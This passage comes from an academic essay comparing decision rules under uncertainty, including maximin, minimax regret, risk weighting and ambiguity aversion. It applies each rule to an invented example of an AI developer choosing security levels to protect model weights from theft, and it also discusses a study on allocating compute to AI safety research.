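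Rawls discusses a similar difficulty. One option yields 0 or n, depending on the circumstances, and the other yields 1/n or 1. Under maximin, the chooser always takes the second, because its minimum, 1/n, is more than 0. If n is a million, the chooser gives up a possible million to raise the minimum from nothing to a millionth. Rawls answers that such choices can't arise when people design the basic institutions of a society. But they can arise in security. When every level fails in outcome D, a developer following maximin chooses SL2 over SL3 because its worst loss is 1,000 rather than 1,002, and so accepts a loss of 50 instead of 32 in outcome C.

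Economists often put the objection more generally by saying that maximin makes sense only for someone who is infinitely risk-averse. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks this is a mistake. The objection relies on examples with known probabilities, such as Harsanyi's traveller, who can look up how often planes crash, whereas the rule's defenders want it for cases where nobody knows the probabilities.

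Economists who follow Savage respond that people always act as if they had assigned probabilities. Sunstein accepts that one can infer probabilities from people's choices, but says that one could do the same with his two Labradors, and he denies that such numbers must have any basis in fact. He borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster, who supposed that a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would consider acting on it.

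Sunstein also thinks complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can usually put some limits on a probability, which he calls bounded uncertainty. For example, if they know the chance of a disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, the complaint about excessive caution regains some force. In such cases, he suggests a breakeven analysis, which finds the point at which the decision would change and checks whether the plausible range includes it.

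The developer in the example is in this position. Across the developer's range for D, from 0.2% to 10%, the switching points calculated earlier rule out SL2 and SL5 but don't settle the choice between SL3 and SL4. Maximin picks SL5, which doesn't have the lowest expected loss at any probability the developer considers plausible. This is a serious objection to using maximin here, though it depends on the invented range and on trusting the theft odds.

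### Precaution with limits

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend a limited version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm even without scientific certainty. In an example from *A core precautionary principle* (2006), one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second if they had no idea of the probabilities. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. He thought that both climate change and genetically modified crops could meet the conditions. Sunstein remarks that the crop example now looks badly out of date, which is a reason for caution about any list of qualifying threats. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the whole approach. It argues that no single decision rule can capture what precaution is, based on the varied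 precautions used in navigation.

Gardiner's conditions don't help much when a precaution is expensive. Sunstein notes that if people could remove a possible catastrophe for a dollar, they would hardly need a theory to tell them to do it. For harder cases, he considers how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and what the chooser gives up to avoid the worse one. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin requires choosing the first, but that is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal.

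This comparison favours SL4 in the example, even without probabilities. Moving from SL3 to SL4 reduces the largest loss by 192 and adds 8 to the loss if the model is harmless. Moving from SL4 to SL5 reduces the largest loss by only 30 and adds 50 to the loss if the model is harmless. A developer could still prefer SL5 if it thought a loss of 110 would ruin it and a loss of 80 wouldn't.

Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he includes AI among his examples. He accepts the risk that people will take too many precautions.

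His warning about lost gains applies less to securing weights than to banning a technology, because a developer with strong security can still train and use its models, though more slowly. But his point about waiting applies fully, because nobody can undo a theft of weights.

Sunstein also cites experiments in which people chose principles for distributing income. Most preferred the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum for everyone, over both Rawls's principle, which gives priority to the worst-off, and the highest average alone. A developer could likewise choose the level with the lowest expected loss among those whose largest loss does not exceed some limit. With the baseline forecast, a limit between 80 and 110 leads to SL5, a limit from 110 to just under 302 leads to SL4, and a limit of 302 or more leads to SL3. The developer would still have to justify the limit, but a wide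 range of limits leads to SL4.

### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is distrust of the probabilities, and the other is risk avoidance, which means caring more about bad outcomes than their probabilities alone would justify. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, develops risk avoidance into a rule that gives worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring better ones.

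In one version of Buchak's rule, the chooser ranks the outcomes from best to worst. If the outcomes down to some point in the ranking have a combined probability of p, they get a total weight of p², and the worse outcomes get the rest. In the baseline forecast, A has a probability of 0.6, so its weight is 0.36. A and B together have a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 0.81, which leaves 0.45 for B. The same calculation gives C about 0.17 and D about 0.02, roughly twice their probabilities.

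| Level | Expected loss | Loss with Buchak's weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 12.5 | 23.0 |
| SL3 | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| SL4 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| SL5 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

The developer now chooses SL4 instead of SL3. Unlike maximin, this rule still chooses SL4 if the developer lists theft and no theft separately, with weighted losses of about 15.0 for SL4 and 16.6 for SL3. The squared weights are one choice among many, and Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ widely in how cautious they are.

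However, Buchak argues that when a decision affects other people, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, unless we know otherwise. If Buchak is right, the developer should give bad outcomes more weight when they harm people outside the company than when they cost the company its own money.

### Which outcomes to list

Maximin needs no probabilities, but the developer has to decide which outcomes are possible. In the original table, maximin can select any of the four levels, depending on that decision.

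| Outcomes listed | Largest loss, SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Maximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 2 | 10 | 60 | SL2 |
| A and B | 10 | 8 | 12 | 60.4 | SL3 |
| A, B and C | 50 | 32 | 20 | 62 | SL4 |
| A, B, C and D | 500 | 302 | 110 | 80 | SL5 |

Manski describes such a list as subjective but not arbitrary, because evidence and plausible theory should support it. The list can contain only outcomes that someone has thought of. If the developer lists ever larger disasters with no upper limit, the possible loss is unlimited at every security level, and maximin can't rank the levels. The expected-loss rule has this problem only when the forecast has a fat enough tail.

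Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic would keep the list short, but Sunstein points out that calling an outcome unrealistic is already judging its probability. Suppose the developer ignores any outcome with a probability below 1%. If its forecast for D rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, it moves from SL4 to SL5, and its expected loss jumps from 12.4 to 60.5. The expected-loss rule also switches levels at some forecasts, but the two levels have equal expected losses there, so a small error in the forecast does little harm.

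### When strong security has its own worst case

The original table includes the cost of SL5 but no danger from it. Suppose SL5 slows the developer down so much that a less careful company might build a model like D first, causing 1,000 units of damage. Each percentage point that SL5 adds to the chance of this adds 10 units to its loss in outcome D. If SL5 adds over 3 percentage points more than SL4 does, maximin switches to SL4. If the developer treats losing the race as a separate event that could happen at any level, every level has a catastrophe in its row, and maximin can again choose the cheapest level.

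Buchak criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle for considering only one kind of worst case, even though every policy carries some risk of harm. Sunstein likewise warns against removing one danger in a way that creates others. Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow a developer, but a delay of months could matter if, as the Apollo essay predicted, several groups are less than a year behind the leader.

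Weak security can also lose the lead, and faster, because a rival that steals the weights catches up at once. The table already counts this as damage from theft, so the developer should add only the danger from the delay. It should also be wary of its judgement that its rivals are less careful, since every developer has a motive to believe this. If the company that overtakes it is just as careful, the developer suffers a commercial loss rather than a catastrophe, and the case against SL5 is much weaker.

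## Minimax regret: limiting the largest avoidable mistake

Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the security level whose largest regret is smallest. A level's regret in a capability outcome is how much more it loses than the best level for that outcome, which is the loss that a different choice would have avoided. For example, SL3 loses 32 in outcome C and the best level, SL4, loses 20, so SL3's regret in C is 12. Maximin, by contrast, compares total losses, including damage that no security level would have prevented. Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Wald's book, because he thought that applying maximin to total losses was far too pessimistic.

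| Level | A | B | C | D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 420 | 420 |
| SL3 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 222 | 222 |
| SL4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| SL5 | 60 | 52.4 | 42 | 0 | 60 |

The developer chooses SL4, which is never more than 30 worse than the best level. SL5, the maximin choice, could be 60 worse if the model is harmless. Under the baseline forecast, SL4's expected loss is 12.5, only 3 more than SL3's.

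The rule doesn't use D's probability, but it is sensitive to D's damage. SL4 costs 50 less than SL5, and its chance of theft is 8 percentage points higher. If the damage in D is X, and X is large enough to make SL5 the best level there, SL4's regret in D is 0.08X − 50. When X exceeds 1,375, this regret exceeds 60 and the choice moves to SL5. Damage 40% higher than the example's invented 1,000 would be enough to change the choice. If D's probability is 1%, the expected-loss rule moves to SL5 only when the damage exceeds 61,000.

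### Damage that no level prevents

Suppose, as in the earlier test of maximin, that the strongest thieves succeed at every level in outcome D. The regrets in D then equal the security costs of 0, 2, 10 and 60. The largest regrets become 30 for SL2, 12 for SL3, 10 for SL4 and 60 for SL5, so the developer still chooses SL4, though only narrowly. Under maximin, the same change moved the choice from SL5 to SL2.

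Adding the same amount to every security level's loss in a given outcome leaves the regrets unchanged. A developer using this rule therefore doesn't have to estimate harm that would happen whichever level it chose, such as harm from a similar model stolen from a competitor.

Minimax regret does need the odds of theft. Suppose the developer distrusts those odds and makes the thief's strength part of the outcome. One outcome then combines a model like D with a thief who can beat SL4 but not SL5. The loss is 1,010 under SL4 and 60 under SL5, so SL4's regret is 950. The largest regrets for SL2 and SL3 are even higher, while SL5's never exceeds 60. The developer would therefore choose SL5 even if it thought such a thief extremely unlikely. Maximin erred in the opposite direction, selecting SL2, when the developer listed theft and no theft as separate outcomes.

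### Choosing a point within a range

The rule gives a simple formula if the developer can choose any security level s on a continuous scale. As in the quantile rule, each unit of shortfall adds u to the loss and each unit of excess adds o. But the developer has no forecast of the required level and knows only that it lies between L and U.

The largest regret from too little security is u(U − s), which occurs if the requirement turns out to be U. The largest regret from too much is o(s − L), which occurs if it turns out to be L. Raising s reduces the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

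u(U − s) = o(s − L), and therefore s = (uU + oL) / (u + o).

If the required level is between L = 2 and U = 5, and a shortfall is 9 times as bad as an equal excess, the level that minimizes the largest regret is s = (9 × 5 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 4.7. Raising U by one unit raises s by 0.9, while raising L by one unit raises it by only 0.1, so the developer should estimate the top of the range most carefully. The formula assumes that each unit costs the same, but the step to SL5 is by far the most expensive of RAND's levels, so 4.7 is not a recommendation to build something just short of SL5.

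Operations researchers worked out this approach for a newsvendor who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Perakis and Roels (2008), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, derived the orders that minimise the largest regret when the newsvendor knows only a few facts about demand, such as its mean or variance. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024), which includes their result for a known range as a special case, describes the best order as the one at which an imagined opponent could do equal harm by choosing high demand or low demand. Chen and Xie (2020), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, say that researchers adopted regret for this problem to avoid both the pessimism of maximin and the optimism of maximax, which considers only the best case.

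Minimax regret uses no forecast, but the developer would also get 4.7 by treating every requirement between 2 and 5 as equally likely and applying the quantile rule. *Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems* (2024) gives the newsvendor's best order under this uniform forecast, and the formula is the same. This fits another finding by Perakis and Roels, that the forecasts with the highest entropy, which assume the least beyond the known facts, do well when judged by regret. When only the range is known, the forecast with the highest entropy is the uniform distribution.

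Maximin gives 4.7 as well if the losses count only the mismatch between the chosen and required levels. A perfect match then has a loss of zero, so the losses already equal the regrets. But a real developer pays for all its security, including the part it turns out to need. If each unit of security costs o, each unit of shortfall must do damage of u + o for the net cost of a shortfall to be u. The worst loss occurs when the requirement is U, and it is

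os + (u + o)(U − s) = (u + o)U − us.

The worst-case loss falls as s rises, so maximin selects the top of the range, 5. Minimax regret still selects 4.7, because regret excludes spending that the developer would have needed anyway.

### An option nobody would choose

The main flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option can change how the rule ranks the others. Without outcome D in the table, the largest regrets are 30, 12, 10 and 60, and the developer chooses SL4. The developer then considers another option, SL1, which costs 5 less than SL2 but makes theft certain.

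| Level | A | B | C | Largest regret with SL1 | Largest regret without SL1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 0 | 7 | 75 | 75 | – |
| SL2 | 5 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| SL3 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| SL4 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| SL5 | 65 | 52.4 | 42 | 65 | 60 |

SL1's largest regret is higher than any other level's, so the developer would never choose it. But SL1 has the lowest loss in outcome A, where the model is harmless, so including it adds 5 to every other level's regret there. That raises SL4's largest regret from 10 to 15, and the developer switches from SL4 to SL3, although the losses for both levels are unchanged. A manager who wanted weaker security could get it by adding a very cheap option to the list. If outcome D is put back in the table, adding SL1 makes no difference, because SL4's largest regret is then the 30 in D.

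The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. By his reasoning, if SL4 is better than SL3 when four levels are available, it should still be better when there are five. Chernoff also doubted that the difference between two losses measures regret. Losing 12 when you could have lost 10 may not be as regrettable as losing 112 when you could have lost 110.

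In the same year, the mathematician John Milnor showed that any rule that avoids this flaw without using probabilities must have a different one. He listed conditions that a good rule might be expected to meet and checked which ones each rule met. Three of the conditions distinguish maximin and minimax regret from a rule, often credited to Laplace, that treats all outcomes as equally likely.

| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Minimax regret |
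|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the others | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same loss to every option in one outcome changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listing the same outcome twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |

The example shows each kind of failure. Minimax regret fails when SL1 is added to the list, and maximin fails when unstoppable theft adds to every loss in D. If the developer assigned equal probabilities to the outcomes, it would choose SL4 from the original table, with an average loss of 38 compared with 65.6 for SL5. But if it split D into five outcomes with identical losses, it would switch to SL5.

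Milnor proved that no rule can meet all three conditions in the table along with a few basic ones, such as that the names of the outcomes shouldn't matter. The expected-loss rule with a real forecast meets the three, since splitting an outcome also splits its probability. It violates the condition about names because it treats outcomes differently according to their forecast probabilities.

One reply to Chernoff is that SL1 is relevant. Milnor found that a new option can change the ranking under minimax regret only if it beats every existing option in at least one outcome. SL1 does so when the model is harmless, so if SL1 is available, choosing SL4 for a harmless model wastes 15 rather than 10.

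A more radical reply is that a decision rule need not be consistent across menus. Manski (2023), in *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, would judge a rule by its consequences rather than by axioms, which only make hypothetical choices consistent. Manski wants a rule that leads to a good decision among the options actually available.

That is persuasive when the options are fixed, as when a doctor must choose between two licensed drugs. With security levels, the options are less clear, because someone has to decide whether a level that takes years to build counts as available. A sensible precaution is to list only the levels that the developer could and would implement, before calculating any regrets. If SL5 is removed from the original table because nobody can yet build it, minimax regret selects SL4.

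### Manski's case for the rule

Manski recommends minimax regret because regret measures the loss that comes from not knowing the outcome. A developer that knew the outcome would have zero regret. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) adds that a rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every possible state of the world. The developer can rely on this without deciding which state is likely.

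Minimax regret is most useful when someone has to act on imperfect evidence. Manski proved that when a person uses data to choose between two treatments, the regret equals the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the harm from that mistake, whereas conventional tests don't account for the harm.

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example in which patients live one year on average with the existing treatment and either four months or five years with a new one. Researchers use a conventional test, with a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better. The regret is 0.05 × 2/3, or 1/30 of a year, if the new treatment is worse and 0.2 × 4, or 4/5 of a year, if it is better. Swapping the two error rates cuts the largest regret from 4/5 of a year to 1/5.

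A developer could make the same mistake by keeping its weights at SL3 until it had strong evidence that the model would be dangerous. Suppose it can move to SL4, and its forecasting method has a 5% chance of a false alarm in outcome A and a 20% chance of missing the danger in outcome D. A false alarm adds 8 to the loss, so the expected regret in A is 0.4. A miss raises the loss from 110 to 302, a difference of 192, so the expected regret in D is 38.4. If the error rates were swapped, the expected regrets would be 1.6 in A and 9.6 in D.

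Maximin can make evidence useless. According to lecture slides from CeMMAP, a research centre in London, someone who uses maximin to judge new treatments never approves any, because the worst case is always that the new treatment is bad. Under minimax regret, the same person approves a treatment if its estimated effect is positive.

But minimax regret can also ignore evidence. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of this literature, describes a result by Jörg Stoye about treating patients who differ in some characteristic, such as age. Unless the planner assumes a limit on how much the treatment's effect can vary with age, the rule uses only data on patients of exactly the same age as the one being treated. If there are none, it assigns the treatment by a coin toss. A new AI model is like a patient of an age that nobody has studied. To learn from earlier models, the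 developer has to assume that the new one will resemble them to some degree, and minimax regret doesn't determine how much.

Opocher also reports a common complaint that the largest regret often comes from an implausible state. In the example, SL4's largest regret comes from outcome D, which may have a probability of only 0.2%.

Another difficulty is that someone who commits to a minimax-regret rule before the data arrive might reasonably want to abandon it after seeing them. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) compares such a rule with conventional tests. In 18 subgroups of people, the rule withheld a treatment even though the evidence for it passed a test, at the 5% level in 2 subgroups and at the 10% level in another 16. A developer that decides before training which test results would raise its security level could face the same difficulty.

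### Can security be split?

When a planner can give different people different treatments, minimax regret often recommends using both. Suppose that treatment A cures between 50% and 60% of patients and treatment B cures between 30% and 90%. Giving everyone A could forgo up to 40 percentage points, and giving everyone B could forgo up to 30. If everyone must have the same treatment, maximin selects A for its higher minimum, and minimax regret selects B. But if the planner can divide the patients, Manski showed that the share who should get B is

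(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)],

where L and U are the lowest and highest possible cure rates of each treatment. Here the share is 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%, and the largest regret falls to about 17 points. The planner makes some of each mistake but avoids making either on the whole population.

Security is much harder to split than treatment is in Manski's problem, where a bad result for one patient doesn't cancel a good result for another. If a developer keeps half its copies of the weights at SL5 and half at SL3, a thief will steal a copy from the SL3 half, and that one copy does almost all the damage.

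A company with several training runs could protect some at SL5 and the rest at SL4. That would help if each model posed a separate danger. But models that a company trains in the same year probably have similar abilities, so a thief who took the least protected one would get most of the others' abilities too.

The developer could also choose at random. If it picks SL5 with probability q and SL4 otherwise, its average regret is 10 + 50q in outcome A and 30(1 − q) in outcome D. Setting q to 25% makes these equal and reduces the largest average regret from 30 to 22.5. But if the developer ends up with SL4 and the outcome is D, its regret is still 30. Opocher thinks such rules have very limited practical use because it is hard to imagine a policymaker leaving a decision for a whole population to chance. Choosing at random would also save little money here, since the developer would have to build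 SL5 before it could be selected.

The SL5 Task Force proposes building the slow parts of SL5 now and activating the rest within six months, which is closer to a workable split. The developer pays part of the cost of SL5 and gets the option to move up to it, although a thief could still copy the weights before the developer does so.

### Giving one mistake more weight

Minimax regret treats a unit lost to a theft and a unit wasted on security as equally bad. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) allows one kind of mistake to count for more. The planner finds the largest regret from adopting a new treatment when it is worse and the largest regret from rejecting it when it is better. The planner then multiplies the first by a weight K and minimizes the larger of the two results.

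This makes it possible to calculate how much weight a conventional test gives to each mistake. Opocher reports that a one-sided test at the 5% level corresponds to a K of about 102, and a test at the 1% level to about 970. With the 5% test, the largest regret from adopting a worse treatment is about 0.008 times the standard error of the estimated effect, while the largest regret from rejecting a better one is about 0.84 times. K is large because it has to offset that difference. Few researchers who use the 5% level would say they consider a harmful treatment a hundred times worse than a missed cure. The CeMMAP slides get a weight of only 19 for the same test if a mistake counts the same whatever its size, which is also the ratio that the quantile rule gives for a 95% standard.

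*When is statistical evidence strong enough* (2026) uses a similar weight but lets researchers pay for follow-up data. The best rule then sets a lower and an upper threshold for the first results, and researchers collect more data only if the results fall between them. A developer could similarly wait for tests on an early checkpoint before choosing its level for the rest of the run, as long as nobody steals the checkpoint first.

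In the example, a developer that counts regret from too little security more than twice as heavily as regret from too much moves from SL4 to SL5. If it instead gives more weight to regret from too much security, it moves to SL3 once that weight exceeds about 22, and to SL2 once it exceeds 210. So a developer that used the weight implied by a 5% test against unnecessary security would choose SL3, and one that used the weight implied by a 1% test would choose SL2. The comparison is loose because Tetenov's weights belong to a problem with normally distributed estimates, but it shows how strongly a developer favours weak security if it demands ordinary scientific proof of danger before it strengthens security.

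### Fixing safety research before knowing how it works

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to another decision made before knowing how an AI technology will turn out. An AI developer initially devotes 50% of its computing power to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator must set new shares without knowing how well safety research will work, and those shares stay fixed for the whole period in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing the best human experts.

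The regulator wants to minimise the probability of a catastrophe in which humans permanently lose control of AI, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period, and no milestone in AI capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works: a baseline, nine that change a single feature, for example by making safety research a quarter as productive, and three that combine several changes. The calculation covers 11,804 combinations of shares for each possibility. A combination's regret under a given possibility is its probability of catastrophe minus the lowest probability achieved by any combination within both limits under that possibility.

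If customers can use all the computing power that becomes free when the period ends, the regulator should keep capability research at 50% and raise safety research to 14.5% by reducing the customers' share. In ten of the 13 possibilities, the regret is zero to two decimal places, so the regulator would have chosen the same shares if it had known how safety research works. In the other three, safety research also speeds up capability research, and the regret reaches 5.9 percentage points. Customers lose less from extra safety research in those three cases, so a regulator that had known this could have chosen more of it.

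Gan also uses regret to work out which information would help the regulator most. Learning in advance whether safety research speeds up capability research would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. The same method works for security levels. If the developer could learn before training whether the outcome would be D, its largest regret would fall from 30 to 10, since it would choose SL5 for D and SL4 otherwise. Learning only whether the model would be harmless would leave the largest regret at 30.

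A choice with little regret can still leave AI dangerous. In one of the 13 possibilities, the danger continues after the period ends, and the chosen shares leave a 99.25% probability of catastrophe, but the regret is zero because no available combination does better. Gan points out that differences between probabilities shrink as the probabilities approach 100%, so measuring regret by the underlying rate of danger could rank the combinations differently. The probabilities also depend on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, and the model includes only one developer.

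Regret here also depends on the menu of options, and the regulator may only choose shares that stay constant. In the baseline, the chosen shares leave a 58% probability of catastrophe. Doing more of the safety research early, still at the customers' expense, would reduce it to 51%. That 7-point improvement exceeds the chosen shares' largest regret of 5.9 points, but it doesn't count as regret because the menu contains no plans that change over time. A developer that compares only four fixed security levels also leaves out such plans, including starting a run at SL4 and moving to SL5 before the late checkpoints exist.

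## Ambiguity-averse rules: deciding with several forecasts

The imaginary developer thinks the probability of outcome D is between 0.2% and 10% but can't say where in that range. Ambiguity-averse rules let it use the whole range instead of settling on one forecast or doing without forecasts altogether.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for such rules comes from bets devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

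| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. In both cases they choose the bet with a known number of winning balls, 30 for bet 1 and 60 for bet 4. No single probability for black can explain both choices, because preferring bet 1 to bet 2 implies that black is less likely than red, and preferring bet 4 to bet 3 implies that it is more likely. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with an extra $100 if the ball is yellow, so someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should also prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

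Ellsberg tried such bets on leading economists and statisticians. Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms, but several others, including Savage himself, broke them and stood by their choices after thinking about it. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg concluded that many people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, though they don't expect it to happen.

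The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied with a coin toss. Suppose you can either take bet 1 on heads and bet 4 on tails, or take bet 2 on heads and bet 3 on tails. Both plans have a one-half chance of winning, whatever colour the ball is. So there is no reason to prefer the plan made of bets 1 and 4, even though most people prefer each of those bets to its alternative. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem. It does remove the ambiguity people were avoiding when they turned down bets 2 and 3.

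### The worst forecast in the range

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain choices like these by supposing that people consider several probabilities possible and judge each bet by its lowest expected payoff. Bet 1 wins with probability 1/3, while bet 2 could have any chance from 0 to 2/3, so it counts as 0. Bet 4 wins with probability 2/3, while bet 3 could have a chance as low as 1/3. Someone following this rule therefore chooses bet 1 over bet 2 and bet 4 over bet 3.

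Stated in losses, the rule is to choose the level whose largest expected loss, over all the forecasts in the set, is smallest.

| Level | Expected loss if D has probability 0.2% | If 1% | If 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 8.6 | 12.5 | 56.8 |
| SL3 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 36.1 |
| SL4 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| SL5 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 62.3 |

The largest values are all in the last column, and SL4's is the smallest, so the developer chooses SL4.

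In the table, SL3 beats SL2 and SL4 beats SL5 under every forecast in the range, so ruling out SL2 and SL5 requires no special rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such preferences "objectively rational" and reserves "subjectively rational" for preferences that depend on comparing worst cases, such as the choice of SL4 over SL3 here.

In this example, the rule gives the same answer as the expected-loss rule with D's probability set to 10%. D has the largest loss at every security level, so moving probability to D from the other outcomes raises the expected loss of every level. The forecast that gives D a 10% probability is therefore the worst one for all four levels. Only the top of the range matters, so the developer could lower the bottom from 0.2% to zero without changing the answer.

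This would no longer hold if different levels had their largest expected losses under different forecasts. Suppose the 0.2% forecast comes from an expert who also thinks SL4 would cost 35 instead of 10 because it would slow research so much. SL4's largest expected loss is then 36.7, under that expert's forecast, while SL3's is still 36.1, under the 10% forecast. The developer would choose SL3, although it would choose SL4 if it believed only the 10% forecast.

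Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, as Savage did for the expected-loss rule, but they replace the sure-thing principle with two weaker conditions. If you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same guaranteed payoff. And if two options are equally good, a mixture of them should be at least as good as either, since mixing can hedge against ambiguity as Raiffa's coin does. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who meets these conditions and a few ordinary ones chooses as if they had a set of forecasts and judged each option by the forecast that is worst for it. The theorem doesn't determine which forecasts belong in the set. The rule becomes the expected-loss rule if the set contains only one forecast, and maximin, which again chooses SL5, if it contains every possible forecast.

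### Mixing pessimism with something else

Judging everything by the worst forecast can seem too gloomy. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, suggested in 1951 that people could combine the worst and best expected results. Under this rule, now called alpha-maxmin, a level's value is

α × largest expected loss + (1 − α) × smallest expected loss,

where α is the weight on pessimism. If α is 0.5, SL3's value is 21.6 and SL4's is 16.5. SL4 is the better choice once α passes about 0.24, so the developer would have to be quite optimistic to choose SL3.

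Ellsberg's own rule combines the worst forecast with a best estimate instead. If the best estimate is the baseline forecast, in which D has a probability of 1%, the developer chooses SL4 unless it gives that forecast a weight of more than about 83%. The rule suits a developer that partly trusts its baseline. It also leaves out the optimistic end of the range, which makes sense if the developer included that end only for completeness.

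Because the same forecast is worst for every level here, both rules are equivalent to the expected-loss rule with an adjusted probability for D. When α is 0.24, the adjusted probability is about 2.5%, the point at which the expected-loss rule switches from SL3 to SL4. The developer now has to decide how pessimistic to be instead of how probable D is. This may be easier to settle, since it concerns the company's attitude and not an unknown fact about its model.

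### Giving each forecast a weight

A further problem with the worst-forecast rule is that it doesn't matter how credible the worst forecast is. A 10% forecast from one eccentric adviser counts as much as one from the developer's entire security team. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, give each forecast a weight for how likely it is to be the right one. In losses, their rule is to choose the level with the smallest value of

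Σ w(P) × φ(expected loss under P),

where w(P) is the weight on forecast P, and φ is a function that grows faster as losses get larger. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to a plain average, and the developer is neutral towards ambiguity. The more sharply φ curves upwards, the more the developer dislikes options whose expected losses vary from one forecast to another.

Suppose the developer gives 90% weight to the forecast of 0.2% for D and 10% weight to the forecast of 10%. These weights are invented.

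| Level | Plain average of the expected losses | Average of their squares |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 0.9 × 7.1 + 0.1 × 36.1 = 10.0 | 0.9 × 7.1² + 0.1 × 36.1² ≈ 176 |
| SL4 | 0.9 × 11.7 + 0.1 × 21.4 = 12.7 | 0.9 × 11.7² + 0.1 × 21.4² ≈ 169 |

(The squares use unrounded losses.) The plain average leads to SL3, while the squared losses lead to SL4. The result with squaring is close, since SL3 and SL4 would tie if the pessimistic forecast had a weight of about 9%. Without squaring, the developer would choose SL4 only if that forecast had a weight above about 24%.

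Squaring the losses in the original table, as in the earlier comparison of ranking and measuring losses, reflects a dislike of large losses even when their probabilities are known. Here the developer first averages the losses under each forecast and then squares each average, which reflects a dislike of not knowing which forecast is right.

Klibanoff and colleagues also consider an exponential φ, for which adding the same amount to every loss leaves ambiguity aversion unchanged. With the same 90% and 10% weights, the developer moves to SL4 if φ doubles at least once every 13 units of expected loss. As φ gets steeper, the largest expected loss dominates the sum, and the rule approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

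One objection is that a developer that can weight its forecasts could average them into one and apply the expected-loss rule. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a guess about which expert is right is less solid than a known probability. Someone might give a particular expert a 20% chance of being the best informed and still want to be more careful than with a lottery whose odds are known to be 20%.

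The smooth rule's main attraction is that it separates the developer's beliefs from its attitude to uncertainty. Suppose one company uses a range for D of 0.2% to 10% and another uses 0.2% to 2%. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, an outsider can't tell whether the first company has worse information or is more cautious. Under the smooth rule, the weights represent beliefs and φ represents caution, so a critic can challenge one without the other, but the developer has to defend both.

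### An imaginary opponent who changes the forecast

Control engineers faced a similar problem when they designed systems using models they knew were slightly wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the engineers' methods into economics. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision maker who has a single forecast but fears that the truth is a distortion of it. The decision maker limits the distortions using relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

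One version of the rule imagines an opponent who sees the developer's chosen level and changes the forecast to make that level look as bad as possible. The opponent pays a penalty for each change, so a level's value is the largest achievable

Σ q × loss − θ × Σ q × ln(q / p),

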